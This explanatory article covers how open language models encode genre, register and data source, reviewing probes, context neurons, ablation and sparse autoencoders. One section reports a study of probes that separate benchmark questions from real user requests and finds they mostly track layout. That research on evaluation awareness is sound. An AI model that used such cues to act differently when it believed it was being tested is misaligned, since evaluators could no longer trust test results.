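# Genre, register and data-source features in language models

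## What are genre, register and data source, and why would a language model represent them?

Genre, register and data source are three ways of sorting texts by kind. A patent, a court opinion and a chat log differ in vocabulary, grammar and layout, and a practised reader can usually tell them apart within a line or two. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. They train on a mixture of all these kinds of text, usually without labels. Researchers can still often recover the kind of text from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at a given layer and token. It is harder to tell whether the activations reflect the kind of text or its topic, because different kinds of text also tend to be about different things. Most of the direct evidence comes from open models of up to about 10 billion parameters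 (the numbers that training adjusts), and it may not apply to much larger ones.

The umbrella term *text type* covers the kind of text a passage is, whether one sorts by genre, by register or by data source.

### Register, genre, style and source

The usual definitions come from corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of real text. Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style* treats the three terms in its title as perspectives an analyst can take on the same text. A *register* is a variety of language associated with a particular situation of use. To describe a register, an analyst describes the situation (speech or writing, how much the participants interact, what they are trying to do), identifies words and structures that are unusually common, and explains how the situation makes them common. For example, face-to-face conversation has many more uses of "I",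 "you" and questions than a news report does, because the speakers are addressing each other while the news writer is addressing nobody in particular.

These differences are matters of degree. Conversation and news reports both contain nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions, and Biber and Conrad stress that very few registers have a word or construction that appears in no other register. A person or a network therefore has to combine weak evidence from many words to detect register.

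*Genre* concerns the conventional structure of a complete text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. A genre marker may occur only once, often at the beginning or end, and is frequently there more by convention than for any function. The first edition of Biber and Conrad also includes a text's purpose and situation in a genre description, so genre partly overlaps with register. Two paragraphs cut from the middle of a business letter still have the register of business correspondence, but they lack the date, greeting and signature that mark the genre. An experiment on short excerpts can therefore test for register better than for genre.

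In this scheme, *style* involves the same sort of pervasive features as register, but they come from the taste of an author or a period. Two novelists may write for the same readers in the same situation and still differ in sentence length.

*Data source* is the collection a document came from, such as Wikipedia or the preprint server arXiv. It is not a linguistic category. Documents from one collection may share a register, but they may also share a markup language, a typical length or artifacts left by the same clean-up script.

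A Wikipedia article and a textbook chapter on photosynthesis share a register at a broad level, but they come from different sources and probably belong to different genres. They share a register because both explain established knowledge, in writing, to readers who do not yet have it. The Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), released in full with *Register identification from the unrestricted open Web* (Laippala, Rönnqvist and colleagues, 2022), places encyclopedia articles and course materials under one main register, "informational description/explanation". Their genres probably differ because the article opens with a one-sentence definition and ends in references, while the chapter may end in exercises. Registers can be defined at any level of detail. Biber and Conrad count academic prose as a register, but also research articles, medical research articles, and the methods sections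 of experimental medical articles. At a finer level, textbooks are a register of their own, so the chapter and the Wikipedia article no longer share one.

Topic is separate from source, genre and register. If the Wikipedia article were about a medieval battle, all three would stay the same. A forum question about photosynthesis would share the article's topic but differ in source, genre and register. Biber and Conrad print a conversation among friends walking to a restaurant, in which the topic changes from a doctoral programme in Chicago to cinnamon candy to coloured lights on a tree, but the pronouns and questions continue throughout.

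Researchers sometimes mix these categories. *Corpus Similarity Measures Remain Robust Across Diverse Languages* (2022) defines register by the context of production (author, audience and purpose) but uses social media, web pages and Wikipedia as its three main registers. Treating Wikipedia as a register is defensible because its articles are written in fairly uniform circumstances, but "web pages" is harder to justify because it includes texts with purposes as different as those of recipes and privacy policies.

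### Two sets of labels: The Pile and CORE

Much of the work on text types inside models relies on The Pile, a public training corpus of 22 labelled sources. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) built it from 825 GiB of mostly English text. They repeated the sources they judged higher quality, so a model is trained on Wikipedia three times for each pass over the ordinary web pages. Nine of the sources show the corpus's range.

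| Source | Contents | Typical topics | Share of the weighted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | Web pages from Common Crawl | Almost anything | 18.11% |
| PubMed Central | Full research articles | Biomedicine | 14.40% |
| GitHub | Source code | Software | 7.59% |
| FreeLaw | US court opinions | Law | 6.12% |
| Stack Exchange | Users' questions and answers | From programming to gardening to Buddhism | 5.13% |
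| USPTO Backgrounds | Background sections of patents | Applied technology | 3.65% |
| PubMed Abstracts | Abstracts of articles | Biomedicine | 3.07% |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles | Almost anything | 1.53% |
| Ubuntu IRC | Chat logs | The Ubuntu operating system | 0.88% |

The labels are exact and require no annotation, because each document's origin is on record. Their linguistic meaning varies by source. FreeLaw and USPTO Backgrounds are each close to a single genre, while Pile-CC contains dozens. PubMed Central and PubMed Abstracts cover nearly the same topics but differ in the kind of document, whereas arXiv and PhilPapers (a collection of philosophy publications) both contain academic prose but differ in subject. Project Gutenberg and Books3 are both collections of books, but the Gutenberg texts date from before 1919, so part of the contrast is style in Biber and Conrad's sense.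 Some labels also reflect differences that are neither register nor topic, such as the LaTeX (typesetting code for mathematics) in arXiv papers and the 21 languages in EuroParl, the proceedings of the European Parliament.

Gao and colleagues also measured how much the sources differ in topic. They fitted topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together, and tested how well a model fitted to the web pages in Pile-CC described the other sources. It fitted GitHub, PhilPapers and EuroParl especially poorly, and topics in programming, logic, physics and law were largely missing from the web pages. A classifier could therefore separate court opinions from web pages by their legal subject matter alone, without using any information about how judges write.

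CORE instead relies on human judgements about each document. Its compilers ran Google searches for very common three-word sequences in November and December 2012 and sampled from the results, to avoid choosing the registers in advance. Four paid coders classified each page using a decision tree that began with the situation of use. The version that Laippala and colleagues released has 48,452 documents, none from social media, with 8 main registers (narrative, informational description, opinion, informational persuasion, how-to, interactive discussion, spoken, and lyrical) and 47 subregisters, from research article to song lyrics.

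A CORE document gets a label when at least two of its four coders agree on it. If the votes split two and two, the document gets both labels and counts as a hybrid. Hybrids are common. About a fifth of the documents labelled informational description are also labelled narrative, and the same is true of those labelled opinion. Laippala and colleagues argue that these splits mostly occur because the documents have traits of several registers, not because the coders were careless. Earlier linguistic analyses of the hybrids support this, so reducing CORE to one label per document loses real information about the texts.

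CORE's labels also partly reflect topic. Laippala and colleagues think it likely that news reports and sports reports, two subregisters of narrative, differ mainly in topic. They also choose not to separate genre markers from register markers, since both help a classifier. When they trained BERT, an earlier language model, to assign CORE labels directly from the text, its best F1 score was 68%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it catches, and 100% is perfect. Document openings gave the best accuracy, as one would expect if conventional genre markers carry part of the signal, though openings also tend to reveal the topic. A middling score on CORE from some other method may therefore be due as much to the labels as to the method.

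### What a predictor gains from the text type

A model that only has to predict the next token has no task called "identify the register". Identifying it pays anyway, and an invented example shows by how much. Suppose a training corpus consists of contracts and forum posts in equal numbers. A certain phrase has probability 0.02 in contracts and 0.0001 in forum posts. Before the phrase appears, the odds are even. Afterwards they are

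$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.0001} = 200 \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of a contract, a probability of 200/201, or about 0.995. Now suppose that the word "shall" has probability 0.03 at the next position in contracts and 0.001 in forum posts. The best prediction weighs the two by how likely each text type is:

$$0.03 \times \tfrac{200}{201} + 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{201} \approx 0.0299.$$

Without any information about the text type, the model would have given "shall" a probability of 0.0155, halfway between the two. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so when "shall" does come next, knowing the text type lowers the penalty from about 6.0 bits to about 5.1. This is a modest reduction for one word, but the text type changes the probabilities of many words in a document, and the reductions add up.

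The inference also has to stay open to revision. Someone on a forum may be quoting a clause from their lease. If the next cue is 100 times likelier in forum posts than in contracts, the odds drop from 200 to 1 to 2 to 1, and the prediction for "shall" drops to about 0.020. (Multiplying odds like this assumes that the cues are independent once the text type is fixed, which in real prose they are not quite.)

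Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out a general version. In their setting, each document comes from a hidden "concept", which fixes how the text tends to proceed, and the ideal prediction averages over concepts:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\, p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\, d(\text{concept}).$$

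With only two concepts, contract and forum post, the formula is the sum above. One of their illustrations is the Wikipedia biography, which typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. That concept is a source, a genre and a topic at once, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, reach a similar point by looking at the loss (the average penalty) at each position in a text. Whatever the network's design, its expected loss at position $\ell$ cannot go below the entropy there, which is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who has the true probabilities and has seen all the preceding tokens:

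$$c_\ell \geq h_\ell.$$

When the statistics of the text do not change with position, $h_\ell$ cannot rise as $\ell$ grows. A model that gets close to the minimum must then be using its context. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers, the standard design for language models, on artificial sequences whose entropy they could calculate, and the loss curves converged on the calculated ones. Context did not lower the loss for tosses of a biased coin, while for a sequence that never has two 1s in a row, one token of context lowered it as far as any amount could. The case closest to text types is a mixture in which each sequence comes entirely from one component. In their toy example, one component is about Harry Potter and another is about Willy Wonka.

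Their framework also limits the argument. They group together all histories that lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows, and an optimal predictor needs to track only which group the current history is in. Telling two text types apart therefore improves prediction only to the extent that they continue differently. For example, two websites that host identical copies of an encyclopedia are different data sources, but distinguishing them doesn't help a model predict the text. The training objective also doesn't favor a linguistic category such as register over topic or leftover markup if those predict the next token equally well.

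This reasoning concerns what an ideal predictor would gain, and doesn't settle what a network does inside. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits the training distribution exactly, which a real model does not. A network could also arrive at 0.0299 without any number that stands for "contract", because the phrase might raise the probability of "shall" directly, as one of thousands of word-to-word associations. Which way a network works can't be inferred from its loss either. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, larger models picked up tasks from a prompt more accurately than smaller ones with the same training loss. Some evidence favours an explicit representation. Riechers and colleagues cite earlier work in which the activations of trained networks mirrored the geometry of an ideal predictor's beliefs. Finding out whether this holds for genre and register in ordinary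 language requires examining the model's internals.

### How researchers look inside

A transformer keeps a running vector (a list of numbers), called the *residual stream*, at each token position. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of everything earlier layers have written. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains that attention layers move information between positions, while feed-forward (MLP) layers work on each position separately. The word "the" looks the same in a patent and in a novel, so any information at that position about the text being a patent must have come from earlier tokens through attention.

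A *neuron* is one unit of an MLP layer, and its activation is its value just after the layer's nonlinearity, which pushes most negative inputs towards zero. Some neurons respond to one recognisable property of the text. Gurnee and colleagues examined seven Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on The Pile, and found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that seem dedicated to broad properties such as "this is Python code". A *context neuron* is active on most tokens of one kind of text and on few tokens of other kinds. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated properties. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model that has more properties to represent than neurons spreads each property over several neurons and uses each neuron for several properties.

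A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. A typical probe for patents multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and labels the text a patent if the total passes a threshold. Gurnee and colleagues limit their probes to a few neurons, sometimes just one, to locate the signal. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) instead average the activations of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B over a whole chunk of text. As a control, they run the same probes on a copy of the model with random weights. The probes do better on the trained model, including on CORE, so training has made the categories easier to detect. This comparison doesn't show whether a probe is detecting genre or topic, and much depends on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe for politicians,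 trained on names of politicians and of other people, cannot separate "politician" from "anything political". Similarly, a probe trained to distinguish patents from novels may have learned to detect "anything technical". A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model may never use.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) looks for structure without labels. It is a separate small network that rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the *dictionary*, whose size is the number of directions. An encoder computes how strongly each direction is active, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

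$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions, and a *feature* is one direction together with its strength on each token. In the basic version, training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total strength, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The penalty keeps most strengths at zero.

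A small invented example shows the mechanism. The activation has just two numbers, and the dictionary has three features: $(1, 0)$, which is active on legal text, $(0, 1)$, active on code, and $(-0.6, -0.8)$, active on chat. The encoder uses the same three directions as its rows, with all biases at zero. For a court opinion that quotes a little code, the activation might be $(3, 1)$. The encoder computes 3, 1 and −2.6, ReLU turns the last into zero, and the decoder rebuilds $3 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (0, 1) = (3, 1)$ exactly. The chat activation $(-1.2, -1.6)$ activates only the chat feature, with strength 2, and is also rebuilt exactly. Three features can therefore share two dimensions, but the reconstruction is not always exact. For example, $(1, -2)$ gives strengths of 1, 0 and 1, and the decoder returns $(0.4, -0.8)$. Real dictionaries have thousands of directions or more and also leave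 errors of this kind. Their features have no names until a researcher looks at the passages where a feature is strongest and calls it, say, "legal", and that name is a hypothesis. Researchers also choose the dictionary's size, and a larger one may replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, which they call feature splitting.

*Ablation* tests whether the model uses a signal. The researcher fixes a neuron or feature at a constant, often zero or its average, and compares the model's predictions before and after. In the example, removing the legal feature from $(3, 1)$ means subtracting $3 \times (1, 0)$, which leaves $(0, 1)$. If the probability of "shall" in contracts then fell from 0.0299 towards 0.0155, and predictions in other texts hardly moved, that would be good evidence that the model uses the feature to predict the wording of contracts. If the predictions didn't change, the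 result would be harder to interpret, because other parts of the network may carry the same information. A large change can also mislead if the constant is a value the neuron rarely takes in ordinary text.

In *steering*, the researcher adds a multiple of some direction $d$ to the activations while the model generates text, $x' = x + \alpha d$, and examines the output. Adding the chat direction to the court opinion with $\alpha = 5$ gives $(3, 1) + (-3, -4) = (0, -3)$. The chat feature is now active at strength 2.4, and the legal and code features have both dropped to zero, although the researcher didn't change them directly. If the model then wrote in a chattier way, the experiment would show that steering can change the output, but the change might come from activating the chat feature or from losing the other two.

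## Can the kind of text be read from a model's activations?

Simple classifiers, called probes, can identify the kind of text from an open model's activations, often with high scores. A probe that uses a whole layer shows whether the information is present there. Researchers can also probe a single neuron to see whether it is enough to identify the text type, then switch it off and see what changes. In both cases, the score depends heavily on which texts the probe has to tell apart.

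### Probes that use a whole layer

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues used language models to produce the first set of labelled passages for their probes. They wrote 68 prompts and had Mistral-7B-Instruct (the chat version of Mistral-7B) suggest similar ones, for a total of 669. The chat model then answered each prompt in at most 500 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo split the answers into chunks of roughly a paragraph and labelled each chunk instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. Human reviewers removed the chunks with wrong labels.

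Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues ran each chunk through Mistral-7B and recorded the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer. They averaged these activations over the chunk's tokens to get one vector per layer. They then trained a range of standard classifiers on 80% of the chunks and tested them on the other 20%. The best reached a macro F1 of 0.98.

*Macro F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for the separate categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Suppose a test set has 90 explanatory chunks and 10 chunks of code, and a classifier calls everything explanatory. It is right 90% of the time. Its F1 for explanatory text is high, because it finds every such chunk and 90% of its calls are right:

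$$\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 1}{0.9 + 1} \approx 0.95.$$

But its F1 for code is 0, so its macro F1 is only about 0.47. A macro F1 of 0.98 across five categories means that no category can have scored much below 0.9, including code, which had just 290 chunks.

The second set came from CORE. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues merged its fine-grained labels into eight registers, gave each document one label, and got a best macro F1 of 0.71. Some of the drop may come from instructional texts, the smallest category. The set has only 214 of them, compared with 6,992 news reports, so about 43 texts in the test portion determine an eighth of the score. A probe that scored 0.75 on the other seven registers and 0.43 on instructional texts would also average 0.71. Using single labels probably lowered the score too, since so many CORE documents are hybrids, and a probe that picks a hybrid's other register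 is marked wrong even though that register also fits.

The registers are also hard to separate with a different model. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues turned the texts into vectors with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small model built to represent whole passages, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The five synthetic categories matched the plot's clusters fairly well, while the eight CORE registers mostly overlapped. A two-dimensional plot discards most of the information a probe could use, so this is only weak evidence that the difficulty comes from the texts rather than from Mistral-7B.

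On both sets, the scores rose with depth and beat those of the random-weights control. That control is harder to beat than it sounds, because a random network still turns each distinct token into its own arbitrary vector, so an average over a chunk keeps a rough record of which words the chunk contained. The control therefore indicates roughly how well a probe can score from vocabulary alone. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues infer from the difference that their probes use true representations and not spurious correlations. This goes too far, since a probe that relied on topic could also beat the control. The rise with depth is ambiguous in the same way, because later layers have combined more context, and that context contains as much information about the subject as about the register.

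The score of 0.98 is also less impressive than it looks. One chat model wrote all the texts, and chat models tend to write stories and instructions in very conventional ways. Neighbouring chunks of an answer share a subject and characters, and the paper doesn't report whether they were kept together in either the training set or the test set. If they weren't, a probe could sometimes get the label right by recognising the story. Some of the labels are also debatable. In a story about an inventor, GPT-4 Turbo labelled the paragraph about his machine as explanatory and the paragraphs on either side as narrative, although a reader would probably call all three part of the story.

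The size of the synthetic set is uncertain too. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues report 3,914 chunks, but their counts by category add up to 3,238. GPT-4 Turbo was allowed to answer "other", and the reviewers removed some chunks, so either could explain the missing 676.

### Fine-tuned classifiers for novels, poetry and drama

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than Words*, studied genre in the literary sense. They took about 45,000 sentences in six languages from Project Gutenberg and set up three tasks, each telling two genres apart: poetry from novels, poetry from drama, and novels from drama.

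The study tests four encoders, which process a whole sentence at once and are used mainly for tasks such as classification. They are BERT, two close relatives called DistilBERT and RoBERTa, and a version of RoBERTa that had already learned to detect metaphors. Despite the study's title, none of them generates text. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders on the genre labels, which changed the encoders themselves as well as the classifier on top. They then tested each encoder's representation of a single sentence, but did not look at separate layers or neurons, or at the activations from before fine-tuning. A high score shows that one sentence contains evidence of its genre and that an encoder can learn to use it. Whether a model already distinguishes genres after ordinary pretraining is a separate question, which a probe on an unchanged model could answer.

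The results varied a lot by language. In separating English poetry from novels, BERT had an F1 of 0.97 for both genres. Averaged over all six languages, the best model scored 0.83 for poetry and 0.85 for novels on that task. In separating novels from drama, the best model averaged 0.82 for novels and 0.71 for drama. The English poetry task may be unusually easy, because Shi and colleagues found that the depth of a sentence's syntax tree (the diagram of its grammatical structure) and the ratio of depth to length are nearly enough to separate the two genres. A classifier could do well by tracking length and complexity.

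Shi and colleagues also tried adding the syntax-tree measures, a count of metaphors, or the pattern of stressed and unstressed syllables to each sentence. If an encoder already extracts this information from the words, supplying it separately should not help. The stress pattern helped most, raising BERT's average scores on poetry against novels from 0.76 for both genres to 0.80 and 0.83. They conclude that rhythm is harder for a model to pick up from text than syntax is.

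The evidence for this is weak. Without the syntax measures, BERT's average is low largely because of its French scores, 0.50 for poetry and 0.40 for novels, which are about what guessing would give. Shi and colleagues suggest that French poetry and novels are syntactically similar, but RoBERTa scored 0.78 and 0.82 on the same sentences, so BERT's training run on French probably went badly. Adding the syntax measures raised BERT's French scores to 0.64 and 0.74. This accounts for all of BERT's average gain from syntax, since its average over the other five languages fell slightly. Adding the stress pattern lowered both RoBERTa models' scores for telling novels from drama by 2 to 5 points. Shi and colleagues do not state how many runs each score is based on, so differences of this size could be noise.

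Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, also trained language models as classifiers, to identify the author or genre of novel from short passages. They then looked for the characteristics that define a style, partly by altering the syntax of the input. An author's style was easier to define than a genre's, though pronouns and word order mattered for both. Model families also seemed to differ in how much they relied on style and how much on memorised text. Memorisation is an alternative explanation for any experiment on published books, because a model that has memorised a novel could assign its genre without detecting anything that novels in that genre have in common.

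### Newer models, and a probe that followed the layout

Some recent probes hold more of the text type constant. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages and probed them for topic, quality and authorship. The authorship probe used 2,157 *Guardian* articles by 13 writers. These articles presumably differ less in register than a patent and a chat log do, so the probe has to rely more on style in Biber and Conrad's sense, although topic could still help because writers have favourite subjects. In later layers, the probe identified the right author for every test article from the activation at a single position no later than the 100th token. But the probe was a small neural network, which can compute things that a weighted sum of the activations cannot.

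Fan and colleagues tested whether adding information about each page to the training text affects what a model represents, and it seems to. On all three tasks, the probes did worst on the model trained on plain text. For authorship, they did best on the models trained with web addresses or with detailed labels of a page's topic and format. Format is the category closest to genre here, but they did not train a probe for it. They looked for it only indirectly, in a model whose training texts each began with the same five meaningless tokens. Attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the document, but a similar analysis by topic and by format found no such clear separation. A probe on the activations might still find one.

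A probe can also get a near-perfect score by detecting a different property from the one it was meant to detect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined probes that separate benchmark questions from ordinary users' requests. Benchmark questions differ from these requests in register and layout, as they are impersonal and many are multiple-choice with four lettered options. The probes may be detecting these differences, although other researchers had taken the success of such probes as evidence that models can tell a test from real use.

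Devbunova trained a standard probe on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt, using 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 user requests of matching length. The probe scored nearly 100%, and Devbunova then investigated further.

The more telling test used two further sets of prompts, which pair each purpose with the other purpose's layout. The first set contains users' requests that DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rewrote as benchmark questions. The second contains opening lines from MuTual, a test set built from everyday conversations. The table gives the share of each set that the probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24, along with the results of a second probe trained on all four sets.

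| Prompts | Purpose | Layout | Probe trained on the first two sets | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Structured | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Users' requests | Real use | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Real use | Structured | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Openings of MuTual conversations | Test | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |

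The first probe had learned to detect layout. It misclassified nearly every case in which layout and purpose disagreed, and the same happened at the other layers. Register made almost no difference. When DeepSeek-V3 gave the users' requests a formal, academic tone but left them free-form, the probe classified about 0% of them as evaluations. When requests had both the academic tone and the benchmark layout, it classified 88–91% as evaluations. Layout alone separated the training sets almost perfectly, so a probe could succeed without giving tone any weight. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may therefore still represent academic tone.

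Devbunova interprets the second probe's success as evidence that it learned the purpose of a prompt when it could no longer rely on layout. The probe may instead have learned to recognise the four collections, which would make it a data-source probe. Its training and test prompts came from the same collections, which have other distinguishing features. For example, the MuTual openings are short pieces of dialogue, and one language model wrote all the rewritten requests. Testing the probe on a fifth collection would help determine which explanation is right.

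The same doubt applies to the synthetic categories that Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues used. Code and step-by-step instructions are often laid out differently from stories, so layout alone could account for much of the probe's 0.98 score.

### Searching for a single neuron

A probe that reads thousands of activation values can exploit many weak correlations at once. The founding study of text-type neurons, by Gurnee and colleagues, instead uses *k-sparse probes*, which can use at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, the probe identifies a single neuron.

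1. Take 8,413 sequences of 512 tokens from nine sources in The Pile: GitHub, PubMed Abstracts, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, FreeLaw, Hacker News (a discussion site), arXiv, the Enron emails and the USPTO patents. Each sequence starts at a random point in its document.
2. Run a model on the sequences, record every neuron in one layer, and average each neuron over the tokens of a sequence.
3. Turn the labels into a yes-or-no question, such as "patent or not". About 11% of the sequences are then positive.
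4. Score each neuron by how much higher its average is on patents than on everything else, and keep the 1,024 neurons with the highest scores.
5. Train a probe on these, drop the neurons with the smallest weights, and retrain. Repeat until $k$ neurons remain.
6. Measure the F1 of the final probe on sequences it has not seen.

In symbols, the score of neuron $j$ in the fourth step is

$$\text{score}_j = \bar{a}_j(\text{patents}) - \bar{a}_j(\text{other texts}),$$

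where $\bar{a}_j$ is the neuron's average activation over all the sequences in a group. The researchers repeat the search for each layer of each model. They need shortcuts like these because the number of combinations is so large. A layer of Pythia-6.9B has 16,384 neurons, which already makes about 134 million pairs.

The sequences start at random points in their documents, so most lack the opening, where many genre markers are. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether probes can detect register, topic and markup.

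Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the neurons, averaging over all their models and more than 100 properties, most of which are not text types. Taking the neuron with the largest difference in average activation gave an F1 of 0.83, as good as a much slower method designed to find the best subset. With eight neurons, the simple method reached 0.89. Neurons picked at random scored 0.57 with one neuron and 0.76 with eight, so information about a label is evidently spread over much of a layer. A neuron that predicts a text type well is therefore a convenient place to read it, but probably not the only one.

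### Patents, Go code and French

Averaging over a sequence hides which tokens a neuron responds to. A neuron that is active only on French nouns, for example, would still have a high average on French text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recorded the candidate neurons' activations token by token over larger samples. They confirmed several as context neurons, including one for US patents and others that each respond to a single language in the proceedings of the European Parliament or to a single programming language.

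One neuron in the seventh layer of Pythia-1B responds to the programming language Go. Many languages have the keyword "return", but this neuron is active on that word only when the surrounding code is Go. The distinction is useful for prediction because Go functions often return a result together with an error value, so the tokens likely to follow "return" differ from those in Python. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one function of context neurons is to resolve ambiguous tokens in this way.

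Many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments, the notes programmers write in ordinary language. A comment has the same data source as the code around it, so these neurons are not detecting the source. They seem to respond to what the text is like at that point. The French neuron, by contrast, is active outside French text, on French names in other languages. High scores can hide such exceptions. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of arXiv papers but was active more often on other text, mostly section titles.

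Comparing a neuron's precision and recall, the two quantities combined in F1, can reveal that it represents something broader or narrower than the category being tested. A neuron with high recall but low precision for patents is active on nearly all of them but also on many other texts, so it may represent something broader, perhaps technical prose in general. If it is active only on patents but misses many of them, it may represent something narrower, such as descriptions of mechanical parts. The first pattern also fits a neuron that responds to several unrelated properties, so a researcher still has to read the texts that activate it.

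Topic is less of a confound for the language neurons than for the patent neuron. The parliamentary texts share a setting, a style and a range of subjects, so topic is little help in separating French from German, whereas a probe can easily use it to separate patents from emails. However, Gurnee and colleagues note that a "French" neuron found in the parliamentary data might depend on the parliamentary style.

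Gurnee and colleagues had expected text types like these to get neurons of their own. Two phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors" can never end at the same token, so one neuron can respond to both without much confusion. A text type, however, is present throughout a document, alongside the document's other properties. If one neuron stood for both "French" and another property common in French texts, a medium activation could mean either one at full strength or both at half strength, and this confusion would recur throughout the document. Avoiding it may be worth a whole neuron, particularly for distinctions that matter for many predictions. This explanation is plausible but has not been demonstrated. Gurnee and colleagues also stress how hard it is to prove that a neuron responds to nothing else, because a sufficiently rare second trigger would not show up in a random sample.

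### Removing the neuron

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the models use their context neurons by fixing them at zero on every token, one neuron at a time, and measuring the loss. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In Pythia-6.9B, removing one context neuron raised the loss in its own context by only 0.2%.

If the initial loss was 3 bits per token, a rise of 8% adds 0.24 bits, which typically lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 15%. A rise of 0.2% adds 0.006 bits and lowers that probability by about 0.4%.

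The loss on other kinds of text hardly changed, partly because the neuron is already near zero on English text, so setting it to zero there has little effect. The rise in loss on the kind of text the neuron responds to is stronger evidence, because it means the rest of the network was using the neuron's output.

The effect of removing a neuron may be so much smaller in the larger model because each neuron contributes a smaller share of the computation. Pythia-6.9B has 524,288 neurons, about 43 times as many as Pythia-70M's 12,288, and removing one has an effect 40 times smaller. The two ratios are probably this close by coincidence, since the comparison covers only two models and a handful of neurons, but it makes sense that the effect is smaller in a model with more neurons.

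Redundancy would have a similar result. If twenty neurons contribute equally to a signal for French, removing one leaves 95% of it. Gurnee and colleagues ran into something like this with neurons that predict a person's gender or occupation. Removing them one at a time barely affected the model's answers, and they offer redundancy as one explanation. (The other is that the network had worked out the fact earlier and these neurons merely respond to it.)

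A larger model may also split a broad property among several narrower neurons. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of capital letters, for which a small model might have one neuron and a larger model separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. By analogy, a large model might have one neuron for French speeches and another for French recipes. Removing the first would then do considerable damage to the model's predictions on speeches and none on recipes. If the neurons were redundant instead, removing one would do a little damage on all French text. Averaging the damage over all French text would not distinguish these cases. Not every property splits in larger models, and some contexts get a dedicated neuron only in those models.

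The two percentages may be for different kinds of text. Gurnee and colleagues mention French only for the 70-million-parameter model, and the additional context neurons they show for Pythia-6.9B are for data sources. If the 0.2% is for a patent neuron, for example, some of the difference could come from the type of text rather than the model's size. All seven models also belong to one family and were trained on the same data in the same order, so we can't tell from these experiments whether unrelated models develop such neurons.

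If redundancy is the main reason for the small effect, removing a whole group of neurons should do more damage, and for languages it does. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reviews work by Tang and colleagues (2024), who identified neurons that are active on only a few languages. Switching off the set for one language made a model worse in that language. Those neurons were mostly near the first and last layers. In models further trained to follow instructions, *Decodable But Not Detachable* finds them mainly in the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues found their context neurons mostly in the middle layers, so the location seems to vary with the model or the method of choosing neurons.

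*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) identifies the neurons that matter for particular legal tasks, rather than for legal text as a type. These sets of neurons overlap relatively strongly across tasks, and suppressing the neurons for one task lowers accuracy on others. The shared neurons could be involved in legal reasoning, legal vocabulary or the register of legal prose. Measuring the model's loss on court opinions and on casual discussions of the same cases, with and without those neurons, would help separate these possibilities.

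## Which text-type features do sparse dictionaries contain?

Researchers have found features for code, mathematical prose, chat logs, citations and software licences. Most of these features are narrower than a genre or a register. Some are active only on a single word in one kind of text, and others on strings that a reader could recognise from the characters alone. For encyclopedia articles and forum posts, the documented signals are pairs of features that occur together. Researchers have not documented a feature for email or patents, but one may exist outside the published examples.

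A dictionary can mark a text type in three ways. A single feature can stay active through most of a passage, a feature can activate on a particular token only in one kind of text, or a group of features can mark the text type together when none of them does so alone.

### Features that stay active through a passage

The early examples come from the AI company Anthropic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on The Pile, then trained sparse autoencoders on its 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they focused on one with 4,096. The neurons themselves were hard to interpret. For example, one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

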